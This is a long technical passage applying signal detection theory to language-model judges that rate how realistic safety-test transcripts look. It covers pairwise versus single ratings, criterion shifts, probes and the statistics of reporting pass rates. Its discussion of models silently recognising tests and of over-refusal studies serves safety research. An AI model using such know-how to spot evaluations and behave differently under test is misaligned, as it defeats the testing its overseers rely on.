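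In other uses of language model judges, ratings and pairwise choices often conflict. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the term score-comparison inconsistency for cases in which the lower-rated answer wins the comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average ratings of two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models still picked winners in pairs, but on many questions where the ratings barely differed, they often changed their choice when asked again.

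Signal detection theory can easily explain such results, because a forced choice between two items with nearly equal evidence is close to chance. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise argues that inconsistency depends on how far apart the items in a pair are. But Menon's judges rated the evaluation transcripts as clearly unrealistic and the deployment transcripts as much more realistic, so these pairs should have been easy.

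### What could explain the gap

Part of the gap comes from averaging. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings of each answer and found that a judge's rating of the same text varies from call to call. An average of three ratings varies less than a single rating. Menon averaged three ratings but counted every pairwise answer separately in the win rate, which gave the ratings an advantage.

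The advantage is largest if all the variation in the evidence is random variation between calls, because averaging three ratings then multiplies d′ by √3. For Opus 4.5, the illustrative d′ of 2.2 from the section on position bias would rise to 3.8, and the predicted win rate would fall to 0.4%. Even without averaging, a judge with a d′ of 2.2 would completely separate ten evaluation transcripts from ten real ones about one time in seven. The result for Opus 4.5 is therefore not very surprising.

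Averaging would raise Sonnet 4.5's illustrative d′ from 0.58 to 1.0 at most, for a predicted win rate of 24%. A judge with a d′ of 1.0 would separate the two sets completely only about three times in 1,000. At a d′ of 3, the chance of complete separation would be about 50%, so 3 is a reasonable guess for Sonnet 4.5's averaged ratings. The d′ for a single rating would then be between 1.7 and 3, still at least three times the d′ from the pairs.

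A longer prompt and less reasoning per transcript may both have made the judge less precise when it judged pairs. Menon cut the evaluation transcripts to 75,000 characters, and the deployment transcripts were shorter, so adding a deployment transcript to an evaluation transcript less than doubled the length. The judge also had to spread the same 2,000 tokens of reasoning over two transcripts. To explain the result by themselves, these two changes would have to make the judge's evidence at least three times as variable.

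The evidence for the two transcripts may also be correlated. A positive correlation makes pairs easier to judge, as with the matched coding sessions earlier, so it can't explain the gap. A negative correlation, in which one transcript tends to look more real when the other looks less real, would make pairs harder. But even a perfect negative correlation wouldn't explain the gap, because it would raise the standard deviation of the difference only from √2 to 2, and the win rate would be about 20% for a judge with a d′ of 1.7.

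It seems more likely that the second transcript changes the average evidence as well as its variation. Menon's order experiment gives some support. Opus 4.5 called one evaluation transcript "the obvious test scenario" when it came first, but found more authentic elements in it when it came second. If the text next to a transcript can change how the judge reads it, the judge's rating of that transcript alone may not predict its choice in a pair.

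The question also changed, from whether a transcript was real or synthetic in the rating prompt to which of two transcripts was more realistic in the pairwise prompt. A strange conversation can be obviously real but atypical, so a judge might give it a high rating alone and still rank a smooth simulation above it.

The difference in transcript type may have made this worse, since the evaluation transcripts were coding sessions with tools and the real ones were chats. If Sonnet 4.5 gave low ratings to all coding sessions, it could separate the two sets without detecting anything synthetic. In pairs, a tendency to pick coding sessions could have the opposite effect. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 picked coding sessions over WildChat conversations, though the WildChat conversations were harmful or unusual and Menon's were technical.

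### An experiment that would decide

To find the cause, a researcher could change one thing at a time between the single rating and the forced choice. They would keep the judge, transcripts and wording the same, and score each answer individually instead of averaging them.

| What the judge sees | What it gives | A drop in sensitivity from the row above points to |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | A rating | (starting point) |
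| One transcript and unrelated text as long as a second one | A rating of the transcript | Length |
| A real and a synthetic transcript | A rating of each | The effect of one transcript on the other |
| A real and a synthetic transcript | A choice | The question or the form of the answer |

The third row would also show how strongly the evidence for the two transcripts is correlated, because the judge rates both in the same call. The real transcripts should include coding sessions with tools. If the judge rates those sessions low too, the complete separation in Menon's experiment had little to do with realism.

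The comparison should use the area under the ROC curve, which predicts accuracy on pairs without assuming equal variances. That assumption can fail even in well-controlled experiments. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, two monkeys with impaired vision on one side did both a yes/no and a forced-choice task. The experimenters traced the yes/no ROC curve over thousands of trials by varying how often a stimulus appeared. The curve was lopsided, so they rejected the equal-variance model and used a different measure of sensitivity. With a language model, collecting ratings would be a much faster way to trace the curve.

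Ahlqvist and colleagues have used both formats in critique refinement. An earlier version scored each draft alone, using the probability that the target assigned to "deployment" instead of "audit". The later version had the target choose between two drafts. Both versions gave the same pattern of gains across targets. This is weak evidence that the formats agree, since most of the improvement seems to come from the critiques, which both versions used.

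### Ratings as a check on the realism win rate

When Kissane and colleagues introduced their realism win rate, they compared it with two other measures. Sonnet 4.5 read each of the reward hacking audits on its own and rated it from 0 (certainly an evaluation) to 10 (certainly real). Another instance checked how often the target said it might be in a test. By all three measures, access to real prompts, tools and codebases made the audits more realistic.

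The ratings and win rates disagreed more on individual transcripts. The ratings clustered around a few values, while the win rates varied smoothly. When Sonnet 4.5 rated real transcripts, the scores had two peaks, and it sometimes expressed high confidence that real Claude Code sessions were tests. Kissane and colleagues preferred pairs partly because nobody knew how well calibrated models were at rating single transcripts. They also found the win rate more useful for improving audits step by step, since a small improvement can raise the win rate without moving a rating from one cluster to the next. They still recommend using several measures.

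Some of these objections are weaker than they look. A win rate would vary more smoothly than a single rating in any case, because it averages 25 verdicts. Confident mistakes about real sessions matter less if the judge rates the audits even lower. Poor calibration moves the criterion, but a researcher who collects ratings of real transcripts can calculate the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the criterion. A forced choice compares audits with real transcripts automatically, because every pair contains a real transcript.

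The clustering of ratings is a more serious problem. Suppose a judge gives 80% of real sessions a 9 and the rest a 1, and gives 80% of audits a 1 and the rest a 9. If tied ratings count as half, the area under the ROC curve is 0.80. But if the judge has normally distributed evidence and reports only which side of a neutral criterion it falls on, its d′ is 1.68. It would then be right on 88% of pairs, because a forced choice lets it compare two transcripts that would both have received a 9.

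The wording of the rating question may have caused some of the mistakes. It asked whether the transcript's main purpose was to help a real user with a genuine task or to test the AI's performance. A developer who gives a coding assistant a toy problem to see what it can do is a real user but is also testing the AI. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that requiring one answer loses information when more than one is reasonable, and suggests letting raters select every answer they could defend. For a realism judge, it might be simpler to ask only where the transcript came from, as Menon's rating prompt did.

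### Bounds on evaluation awareness

Safety testers want to know whether a model recognises a test while taking it. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat a model's unprompted remarks as a lower bound on this awareness and a prompted comparison as closer to an upper bound.

The two bounds can be far apart. In the early version of critique refinement, the lower bound for Opus 4.7, its average score for voiced awareness, fell from 19% to under 1%. The realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so Opus 4.7 could still pick out the audit in 89% of pairs. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned tests even in ordinary audits, yet those audits were picked as real in only 1% of pairs. Its silence may be weak evidence of what it noticed, since its transcripts sometimes contained no readable reasoning.

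How often a model says it is being tested is a lower bound on how often it is aware of being tested. A researcher who works only on reducing these remarks may remove them without reducing the awareness itself. Anthropic improved Petri 2.0 by hand until models voiced less awareness. It expected unvoiced awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. The remarks can also overstate awareness if the model makes them just as often in real use.

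A question about a single transcript is closer to the model's situation during a test, when it has no second transcript for comparison. But the share of tests it identifies depends heavily on its criterion. GPT-5.4 identified only 18% of the synthetic meetings, though it could probably recognise far more. Researchers can measure this ability better by calculating sensitivity from the model's answers to both real and synthetic transcripts.

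A forced choice also doesn't always give the higher estimate of how well a judge can tell items apart. Sonnet 4.5's choices between pairs suggest that it has trouble recognising Menon's evaluations, but its ratings of single transcripts separate them perfectly from the real conversations. An upper bound has to come from the format in which the judge does best, provided that the judge isn't just telling coding sessions from chats. The 28% to 45% win rates for these transcripts are therefore a poor basis for claiming that Sonnet 4.5 would mistake the tests for real use.

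## Whether language model judges fit the theory's assumptions

Psychologists use signal detection theory mostly to describe people with imperfect senses. The theory assumes that the observer reduces each item to one number, that this number varies by chance, that the numbers for each kind of item roughly follow a normal curve, and that the criterion can move while sensitivity stays the same. Language models meet these assumptions only in part, and the one about chance variation needs the most adjustment.

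### Noise in a judge that repeats itself

A person who hears the same faint tone twice may notice it once and miss it once, so that person can have a d′ for that tone. A language model need not vary this way. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a deterministic model performs identical internal computations on identical inputs. To create something like sensory noise, the experimenters made many versions of each stimulus that differed only in irrelevant details.

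At a temperature of 0, a language model always picks the most likely next word, so a realism judge is close to deterministic. Nearly all the variation in its answers then comes from differences between transcripts. If such a judge has a d′ of 1, it consistently gets about 76% of pairs right, rather than having a 76% chance of being right about each one. Showing it the same pairs again adds almost no information, so the sample size is the number of transcripts, not the number of answers.

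Like a realism win rate, d′ describes a judge together with a set of items. Suppose the evidence for authentic transcripts averages 2 points more than the evidence for synthetic ones, and both kinds have a standard deviation of 1. Then d′ is 2. In a more varied collection with the same averages but a standard deviation of 2, the same judge would have a d′ of 1.

Some models still give varying scores at temperature 0. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models marked the same law exam answers three times at this setting. Claude Opus 4.6 was effectively deterministic, but the scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had average standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39 points. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that the researchers' choice of a temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance in repeated essay scores, depending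 on the judge.

For a judge that answers with one word, let L be the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "authentic" to the probability of "synthetic". At temperature 0, the judge answers "authentic" whenever L is above 0. At a higher temperature T, it answers "authentic" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−L/T)). Adding random noise to L and keeping the cutoff at 0 would give the same probability if the noise followed a logistic distribution (a bell curve much like the normal one) with a standard deviation of about 1.81 × T.

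Sampling at a temperature above 0 therefore lowers the d′ of such a judge, and the loss is larger when L varies less between items of the same kind. In Laubrock's experiments on German texts, the standard deviation of L was between 0.21 and 0.53 for base models and between 0.61 and 2.89 for the versions trained to act as assistants. Sampling answers at a temperature of 1 would cut d′ by about 72% for a model with a standard deviation of 0.53 and by about 15% for one with 2.89. A researcher can avoid the loss by using temperature 0 or reading the log-odds directly.

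A judge's verdicts can also vary for reasons other than noise in this sense. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, at a temperature of 1. Its verdict never changed on ten questions, but on another, its most common verdict came up in only 44% of trials. Constant noise would produce this pattern if some pairs were much closer than others. But the order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so position bias could produce it too.

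### Evidence on one scale

If a judge reduces each transcript to one number, its preferences can't run in a circle. When A looks more real than B, and B more real than C, A must look more real than C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that breaking this rule can make chatbot rankings unstable. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found circles when judges compared texts in pairs, with fewer from GPT-4o than from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Letting a judge reason first made it more accurate but also produced more circles, so judges that reason first may fit the one-number assumption less well.

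Some circular preferences are compatible with a single scale. A judge that tosses a coin for each of three comparisons will produce a circle a quarter of the time. *TrustJudge* also counts a violation when a judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. The model with a zone of indifference predicts this pattern. If the zone extends 1 unit either way and A, B and C have strengths of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C are far enough apart for the judge to prefer A.

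These studies concern the quality of answers, but a realism study that compares every evaluation transcript with every deployment transcript can check for itself whether its judge uses one number per transcript. Suppose the judge compares two authentic transcripts, A and B, with two synthetic ones, Y and Z, and always sees the authentic one first. If it picks A over Y, Y over B, B over Z and Z over A, its choices form a circle that no set of four numbers can explain. A constant position bias can't explain the circle either, because the bias raises or lowers A and B by the same amount. A judge that guessed would produce a circle, in one direction or the other, in an eighth of such sets of four. But if the judge always gives the same answer to the same pair, a single circle is enough to show that it doesn't use one number per transcript.

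The number also may not increase gradually as the facts become clearer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* with questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. A fixed rule scores each question from −3 to +3 by how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, and "yes" is correct for any score above 0. For each of 44 open-weight models, they fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score. Its slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% measures the criterion.

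The models' answers depended on whether a tool would help, but hardly on how much. Among the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, the share of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. None answered "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The questions indicated the size of the problem only through words like "slightly" and "dangerously", which may have been too weak a cue. But a realism judge could similarly respond to any sign of a test and ignore how many there are. Its evidence would then have two peaks instead of following a bell curve.

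### ROC curves from token probabilities

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to check the shape of the evidence distributions. As with the meeting transcripts, the probabilities of the two answer words can give a whole ROC curve from one question per item, because each value of the log-odds can serve as a cutoff.

Laubrock did this with the German words for "human" and "AI", counting different spellings of each word toward its probability and averaging the log-odds over prompts that named the two options in opposite orders. Statistical comparisons excluded any condition in which the model gave the two words less than 30% of its probability, because the log-odds are then a poor guide to what the model would write. The formula for unbiased pairs, d′ = √2 × z(A), converts the area under the curve, A, into sensitivity.

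The curve is most useful when the answers hardly vary. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions with the plain prompt, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. On a balanced test, these models would score close to 50%, so their accuracy would be almost no help in judging whether they could rank the texts correctly.

Confidence ratings served the same purpose in Laubrock's pilot with commercial models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, but under every prompt GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Opus 4.6's ratings showed that it could still rank the whole set of messages well. GPT-5.4's ratings were less informative, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the prompt.

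Ratings give a coarser curve than probabilities do. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites *Rescaling confidence* (2026) for the finding that more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. To get finer ratings, a researcher can average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the "95" it wrote. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), ordinary ratings took at most 12 different values per dataset, while ratings adjusted this way took at least 630.

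Ratings and answer probabilities may also measure different things. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activity just after its answer explained 38% of the variance in its stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained. The two methods can therefore give different curves for the same judge, so researchers should report which one they used. If a judge reasons before answering, the probability of its final word mostly reflects the conclusion it has just written, so repeating the judgment several times or asking for a rating is probably more informative.

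A full curve also shows whether the two distributions have equal spread. If both are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution, so a slope of 1 means equal variance.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured these slopes for three language models, each answering 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability per token of the model's own answer. The experiment tested whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, a slightly different task from judging someone else's text. All 42 slopes, one for each combination of model, temperature and question set, were below 1, which suggests that the evidence varied more for correct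 answers than for wrong ones. The unequal-variance model scored better on standard statistical criteria every time.

This pattern did not hold. Fitting the unequal-variance model directly should give the same ratio as the slope, but for one language model, one estimate was above 1 and the other below. Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, revised in July 2026, found that the automatic scorer had wrongly rejected many long answers. It then re-analysed the same answers, along with those of a fourth model. The table gives the ratios on one question set at a temperature of 1.

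| Model | March: slope | March: direct fit | Later paper: slope before rescoring | Later paper: slope after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Most of the change happened before the scores were corrected, so it probably comes from how the two papers divided confidence into bins. The variance ratio seems to differ between models, and its direction can depend on the analysis. The lines in the later paper were almost straight (R² of at least 0.98). Cacioli takes this as support for normal distributions, but the support is fairly weak because H and F both rise along any ROC curve and most smooth distributions would give a high R². Because the variance ratio is so uncertain, the area under the curve is safer to report than d′.

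### Does the criterion move on its own?

The theory predicts that some changes to a prompt will affect only the criterion. Laubrock tested this on six open-weight base models and their *post-trained* versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. The models judged short chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Some versions of the prompt included a sentence giving the share of the texts that came from an AI.

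Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changed the criterion, c, by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. These averages include many cases in which c had no room to move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. c changed reliably in all 14 comparisons without this problem, and d′ in three of them. Reversing the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. One base model, OLMo 2, called 89% of the chat messages AI with one order and none with the other.

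The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but 28 of the 72 comparisons for the stated share showed a reliable change, so the changes weren't all due to chance. The prediction therefore holds approximately. Researchers comparing two judges, or two versions of a judge, should still use identical prompts, because a difference in wording could easily change d′ by 0.1 or 0.2.

The size of the criterion shift is much harder to predict than its direction. When the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. Each base model added nearly the same amount for every text, but these amounts were only between 0.18 and 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models added between 3.67 and 10.93, and the amount varied considerably from text to text, so the change was not a pure criterion shift. For the post-trained Gemma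 3 4B, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the same sentence named the human share first. Telling a realism judge how many transcripts are synthetic will therefore probably move its criterion in the right direction, but not to the best position.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found similar evidence in a task unrelated to authorship. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, they counted refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms. All 13 models refused more readily with system prompts that stressed refusing (average c of 0.30) than with ones that stressed answering (0.55). The prompts also affected d′, which averaged 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence.

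On a common scale, the prompts moved the criterion, c, more than twice as far as they moved sensitivity, d′. The differences were 0.25 for c and 0.21 for d′, but the formula for c halves the z-scores and the formula for d′ doesn't, so the 0.21 has to be halved before the two are compared. More specific instructions also made models refuse more often without reliably improving their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

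Dong and colleagues changed the models themselves. They looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that separated its "yes" answers from its "no" answers, and pushed the activity along it (steering). They then trained an unsteered copy to imitate the steered model (distillation), and trained another copy on the correct answers instead. Each cell in the table gives the slope, which measures sensitivity, followed by the score at which the model switches to "yes".

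| Model | Before | After imitating the steered copy | After learning from correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33 | 0.55, −2.11 | 1.09, −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88 | 0.73, +0.86 | 1.22, +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36, +2.17 | 0.35, +0.30 | 1.56, −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, +3.47 | 0.42, +0.19 | 1.16, +0.08 |

Imitating the steered copy moved the criterion a lot, but no model's slope changed significantly. For Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, the data were too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in slope. Learning from the correct answers changed both the criterion and the slope.

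Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength partly to keep sensitivity close to its original value, so their result shows that the criterion can move alone, but not that steering always leaves sensitivity intact. Results on six benchmarks not used in training make the finding more convincing. The criterion moved in the same direction in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored, and the area under the ROC curve, available for five of the benchmarks, changed by at most 0.02.

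Temperature is the main exception to the rule that sensitivity stays constant. Cacioli expected it to act like a payoff in a psychology experiment, which moves only the criterion. But as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the area under the ROC curve increased by 0.07 to 0.15 for every model and question set. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 0.74 to 0.81, while the criterion c moved from −2.85 to −2.07. Accuracy fell, from 59% to 34% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, so the models weren't becoming more knowledgeable.

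Cacioli attributes the effect to temperature changing the answer that the model writes, and so the item whose confidence is being measured. This can't happen when a judge gives a one-word verdict on a fixed transcript, where temperature only adds noise. A judge that reasons first is closer to Cacioli's case, because temperature can change which details its reasoning covers. The effect also looks less general in Cacioli's data after the rescoring. For three of the four models, the amount of information that confidence carried about correctness barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. That analysis used a different measure and a narrower range of temperatures, so it doesn't refute the earlier one.

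Cacioli also tried to move the criterion with system prompts, mostly without success. A prompt that asked for caution changed c by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. But that experiment used the probability of a freely written answer as the evidence, and the model made no yes/no decision. The theory seems to work best when the judge chooses between fixed answers about a fixed item, as in most realism tests.

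### Parameters that describe without explaining

The theory is worth using because it predicts what will happen when someone changes a prompt or a model. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a shift towards acting raised accuracy for models that had acted too rarely and usually lowered it for models that had acted too often. Accuracy alone could not have shown which models needed the shift.

A measured criterion c doesn't imply that the model contains a corresponding threshold. The criterion also includes any preference for one of the answer words. Dong and colleagues separated this preference from reluctance to use a tool by reversing the question to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "no". A researcher can check a realism judge in the same way by asking whether a transcript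 is authentic in half of the trials and whether it is synthetic in the other half. The criterion isn't a fixed trait of the model either. Across models, the criterion on the tool questions was uncorrelated (−0.01) with the criterion on When2Call, another benchmark about when to use a tool.

A model can have low sensitivity (d′) even when its internal activity contains the information needed to answer correctly. Laubrock trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from that activity. The probes separated human from AI texts with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The d′ for the models' own answers was often near 0 or negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it ranked the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones.

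Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56), and lowered it in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average stayed fairly similar with other wordings of the prompt, but individual results did not. Moving the question in front of the text changed the effect for a given model and type of text by 0.30 on average, which is almost as large as the average effect.

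A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. In this case the information was also easy to find, since a classifier that only counted words reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages. The gap between the probe's performance and the model's own still matters for tests of evaluation awareness, because a model that fails to pick out the synthetic transcript when asked may represent the difference internally and might act on it. Laubrock's models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the gap could be smaller in the larger models that safety testers care about most.

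In Laubrock's last experiment, d′ depended strongly on the items. Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts gave it a d′ of 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries. On the chat messages, its d′ was −0.58, compared with −0.21 after training with random labels. The features that marked AI writing in the news led to wrong answers in the chats. A realism judge that does well on coding sessions could fail in the same way on conversations, so researchers need to measure its sensitivity on the kind of transcript they want it to judge.

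## How to report how often synthetic items pass as real

A reader who learns only that "the realism win rate was 33%" can't work out the judge's sensitivity or bias, or how much the figure might change with other transcripts. The raw answers contain most of this information. In the invented study used here, a judge compares 50 evaluation transcripts with 25 deployment transcripts and sees each of the 1,250 pairs in both orders. The prompt doesn't allow ties.

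| Order | Picks the authentic transcript | Picks the synthetic transcript | No usable answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic first | 718 | 520 | 12 | 1,250 |
| Authentic second | 929 | 293 | 28 | 1,250 |

### From counts to a result

The pass rate is 520/1,238, or 42.0%, when the authentic transcript comes first, and 293/1,222, or 24.0%, when it comes second. Their average, the balanced pass rate, is 33.0%. Unlike pooling all the answers, averaging the two rates gives the orders equal weight even if one has more missing answers.

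The judge answers "first" on 58.0% of the pairs with the authentic transcript first (H) and on 24.0% of the pairs with it second (F). The z-scores are 0.202 and −0.707. The formulas for pairs then give a d′ of 0.64 and a k of 0.36, which indicates a mild bias towards the second slot. Some researchers report the criterion for pairs as c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] instead. This equals k/√2, or 0.25 here, so a report should state whether it uses k or c. Without the bias, the pass rate would be 1 − Φ(0.64/√2), or 32.5%.

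The judge gave no usable answer 40 times, for example because it refused or used the wrong format. The balanced rate would be 32.5% if all 40 counted as failures to pass and 34.1% if all counted as passes. The missing answers hardly matter here, but they can matter more when they come from a few items. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short answers to science questions. Thirty of its outputs were unusable, all from three questions, and two of those questions dropped out of the results entirely.

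Refusals probably aren't random in realism tests either. A judge is more likely to refuse an alarming transcript, and alarming transcripts are often the easiest to recognise as tests, so leaving out refusals could raise the pass rate. When a judge refuses a scenario under one method, Ahlqvist and colleagues drop that scenario for every method. This keeps the comparison fair, but the averages cover only scenarios the judge never refused.

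If the prompt allows ties, the table needs a column showing the share of ties next to the pass rate. Readers can then compare the pass rate with a forced-choice rate, provided each tie counts as half a pass. Refusals shouldn't count as ties, because a judge that refuses may not have compared the two transcripts.

### How many comparisons there really are

If the 1,250 pairs were independent, the standard error of a 33% pass rate would be √(0.33 × 0.67/1,250), or 1.3 percentage points. But they aren't independent, because each evaluation transcript appears in 25 pairs. If an audit has an obviously fake file listing, the judge will identify it as synthetic in nearly all of its pairs.

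*GYROval* gives the standard correction, Kish's *design effect*, which is 1 + ρ(n − 1). The number of comparisons per transcript is n, and ρ is the correlation between two comparisons that share a transcript. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 24, or 8.2. The 1,250 comparisons are then equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.8 points.

A researcher can get the same answer without estimating ρ by calculating one win rate per evaluation transcript and treating the 50 win rates as the data. If their standard deviation is 27 points, the standard error is 27/√50, again 3.8 points. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared 50 simulated coding sessions with 50 real ones, they based their intervals on the 50 win rates rather than the 2,500 comparisons.

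Menon's 300 comparisons per scenario came from only five evaluation transcripts, 60 for each. If ρ were 0.3, those 300 would give about as much information as 16 independent comparisons, and a win rate of 36% would have a standard error of 12 points. The difference between the two orders is much more certain than the win rate because every transcript appeared in both orders, so the effect of each transcript's realism largely cancels out.

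Pairs that share a reference transcript are also correlated, since some real sessions look staged and lose to almost anything. Let ρ_T be the correlation between comparisons that share an evaluation transcript and ρ_R the correlation between those that share a reference. For 50 evaluation transcripts and 25 references:

(standard error)² = p(1 − p) × [ρ_T/50 + ρ_R/25 + (1 − ρ_T − ρ_R)/1,250]

With a ρ_T of 0.3 and a ρ_R of only 0.1, the standard error rises from 3.8 to 4.8 points, the same as with about 95 independent comparisons. Adding evaluation transcripts would reduce the standard error, but with 25 references it can't fall below 3.0 points.

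*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. In this example, treating all the pairs as independent would make the standard error 72% too small.

The reference term is needed if the claim is about real use, because the references are then a sample, but not if the claim is only about these 25 sessions, because the references are then fixed. The sample is often narrower than its size suggests. Ahlqvist and colleagues drew their 20 Claude Code sessions from about 3,000 donated by four research fellows, and Kissane and colleagues used 25 sessions from one person. How much the result would change with another person's sessions can't be calculated from one person's sessions alone.

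Kissane and colleagues' 50 reward hacking audits came from five scenarios, so the sample size is 50 for a claim about those scenarios but only five for a claim about reward hacking tests in general.

### Intervals

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 independent questions, it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. The interval also has zero width when the observed rate is 0% or 100%.

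The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one. In a pilot run by Menon, no audit with real codebases beat a real transcript in 50 comparisons. The usual interval would run from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1% and should be even wider because the comparisons shared transcripts.

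The Wilson formula assumes independent answers, so a reasonable approximation is to use the effective number of comparisons as the sample size. For the invented study, 95 effective comparisons at 33% give an interval from 24% to 43%. Using all 1,250 comparisons would give 30% to 36%, which is far too narrow.

Resampling, or *bootstrapping*, gets an interval from the data without requiring ρ_T or ρ_R:

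1. Draw 50 evaluation transcripts at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 25 references in the same way.
3. Collect the judge's answers in both orders for every pair of drawn transcripts, counting repeats.
4. Recalculate the pass rates, d′ and k.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of each result.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general rule of resampling the units that match the evaluation's design. The software library *evalci* (2026) likewise resamples whole clusters. A researcher comparing two ways of generating audits should draw the same scenarios and references for both in each resampling round, so that the effect of an unusual scenario or reference is present in both rates and partly cancels in the comparison.

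Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals and intervals based on clustered standard errors both contained the true value too rarely when there was little data. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual clustered formulas. With ten clusters, using the t-distribution helps because it widens the interval from 1.96 to 2.26 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

A third option is a *probit model*, a regression that predicts a proportion through the normal curve. For evaluation transcript i and reference j:

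probability that the synthetic transcript passes = Φ(a + b × o + tᵢ + rⱼ)

The order term o is +1 when the synthetic transcript comes second and −1 when it comes first. The term tᵢ measures how convincing the synthetic transcript is, and rⱼ measures how easy the reference is to beat. Without tᵢ and rⱼ, the model reduces to the difference model, with a = −d′/√2 and b = k/√2. The invented counts give a = −0.45 and b = 0.25. With tᵢ and rⱼ, the model also estimates how much transcripts and references vary, and it can handle missing answers. If the data include both orders of a pair, the model needs a further term for each pair. A large rⱼ is worth investigating, because a real session that nearly every synthetic transcript beats may have been a test itself.

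The two sets of terms change the scale of a and b. If the tᵢ have a variance of 1 and the rⱼ a variance of 0.25, the fitted a would be about −0.68. Dividing by √(1 + 1 + 0.25), or 1.5, brings it back to −0.45. Skipping this step would overstate d′ by half. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a similar model for several judges, with separate effects for the item, the judge and the conditions under which the judge sees the item.

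### The complete report

The table shows what the invented study might publish. Its intervals use the effective sample of 95 comparisons.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model X, version of 12 October 2026, one answer per presentation |
| Prompt | Printed in full, with the format of the transcripts and the example answer |
| Reasoning | On, up to 2,000 tokens |
| Synthetic set | 50 audits, one for each of 50 scenarios |
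| Reference set | 25 coding sessions from 25 users, drawn at random from a named collection |
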